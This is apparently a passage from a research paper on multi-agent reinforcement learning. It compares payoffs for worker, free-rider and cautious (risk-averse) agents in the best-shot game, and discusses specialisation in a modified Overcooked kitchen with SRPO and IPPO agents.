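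Caution wastes effort even where it ends free-riding. In the best-shot game, a worker and a free-rider earn 0.8 each on average, which is the best possible result. A player who always works earns 0.6 with any partner, so two such players earn only 0.6 each. Le Roux and Kelsey likewise note that double effort is inefficient if there is no uncertainty to guard against.

Agents that avoid double effort by keeping fixed roles risk a mismatch with a new partner. They average 0.55 with strangers and 0.8 with known partners, while agents that always work average 0.6 with either. If a fraction $f$ of games are with strangers, fixed roles average $0.8-0.25f$, so always working is better only when $f$ is above 0.8.

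If doing the work lowers an agent's reward by $c$, always working breaks even when the fraction of games with strangers is $f=2c$. That is a fifth of games when $c$ is 0.1, and when $c$ is above 0.5, always working is never worthwhile.

These averages count a failed task only as a lost reward. Mismatched roles leave the job undone in a quarter of games with new partners, which never happens when both agents work full-time. When failure would be a disaster, as when nobody calls the fire brigade, the second worker's extra effort is small compared with the harm it prevents.

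With some randomness in play, caution is a better bargain. The table compares the options, using ε = 0.2 for the last three rows.

| Arrangement | Payoff with own partner | Payoff with new partners |
|---|---|---|
| One worker, one free-rider, no randomness | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Both always work | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| No risk aversion | 0.69 | 0.57 |
| Both players have τ = 10 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| Only the first player has τ = 10 | 0.72 | 0.72 |

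Making both players cautious is now worthwhile once about 42 per cent of games are with strangers. Making only one of them cautious does better. In every training run, the cautious player contributes 93 per cent of the time and the other 16 per cent, so the roles always fit when agents change partners. But someone has to decide which seat gets the cautious agent, and everyone has to follow that rule. If two cautious agents from different teams were paired, both would do the work. The arrangement is also plainly free-riding, with a δ of 0.31.

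Koessler and Pahlke, in *Feedback design in games with ambiguity-averse players*, reach a similar result by controlling what players know. They prove that in a volunteer's dilemma, a designer can choose feedback about past play so that only the player the designer picks volunteers. In the best-shot game, it would be enough to tell the first player nothing and the second everything. The first player would contribute for fear that nobody else will, and the second would see this and idle.

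### Specialisation and the Overcooked kitchen

Unequal roles make sense when a second worker would add little. *Predicting Multi-Agent Specialization via Task Parallelizability* (Mieczkowski, Mon-Williams and colleagues, 2025) proposes that teams of specialists outperform teams of generalists when the environment limits how much of a task can be done in parallel. The best-shot game is an extreme case, because the second contribution is worth nothing.

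But agents can specialise without free-riding. *When Is Diversity Rewarded in Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning?* studies teams that divide their effort among several tasks, and examines which ways of computing the team reward from that effort favour having different kinds of agents. Suppose there are two best-shot jobs, each worth 1 to both players and costing 0.4 to do. If each player does one job, both earn 1.6 and δ is zero. If one player does both, the average is still 1.6, but the worker gets 1.2 and the free-rider gets 2.0.

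Caution can also prevent the fair split. When each player fears that the other will neglect its job, each does both jobs and earns 1.2. Doing both is worthwhile with a stranger who may have picked the same job, because the pair could otherwise complete only one job and earn 0.6 each.

The modified Overcooked kitchen has enough work for two cooks, so an idle cook there is a waste and not a sensible specialist.

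That would change if onions took 20 steps on average to grow back instead of five. The two sources together would then supply at most one onion every ten steps. In a layout where a round trip takes three steps, one cook could collect nearly all of them, and a second would mostly lose points by walking around. Training SRPO and IPPO agents in that kitchen would test this directly. If both SRPO cooks still worked, they should score lower with their own partners than IPPO pairs with one idle cook.
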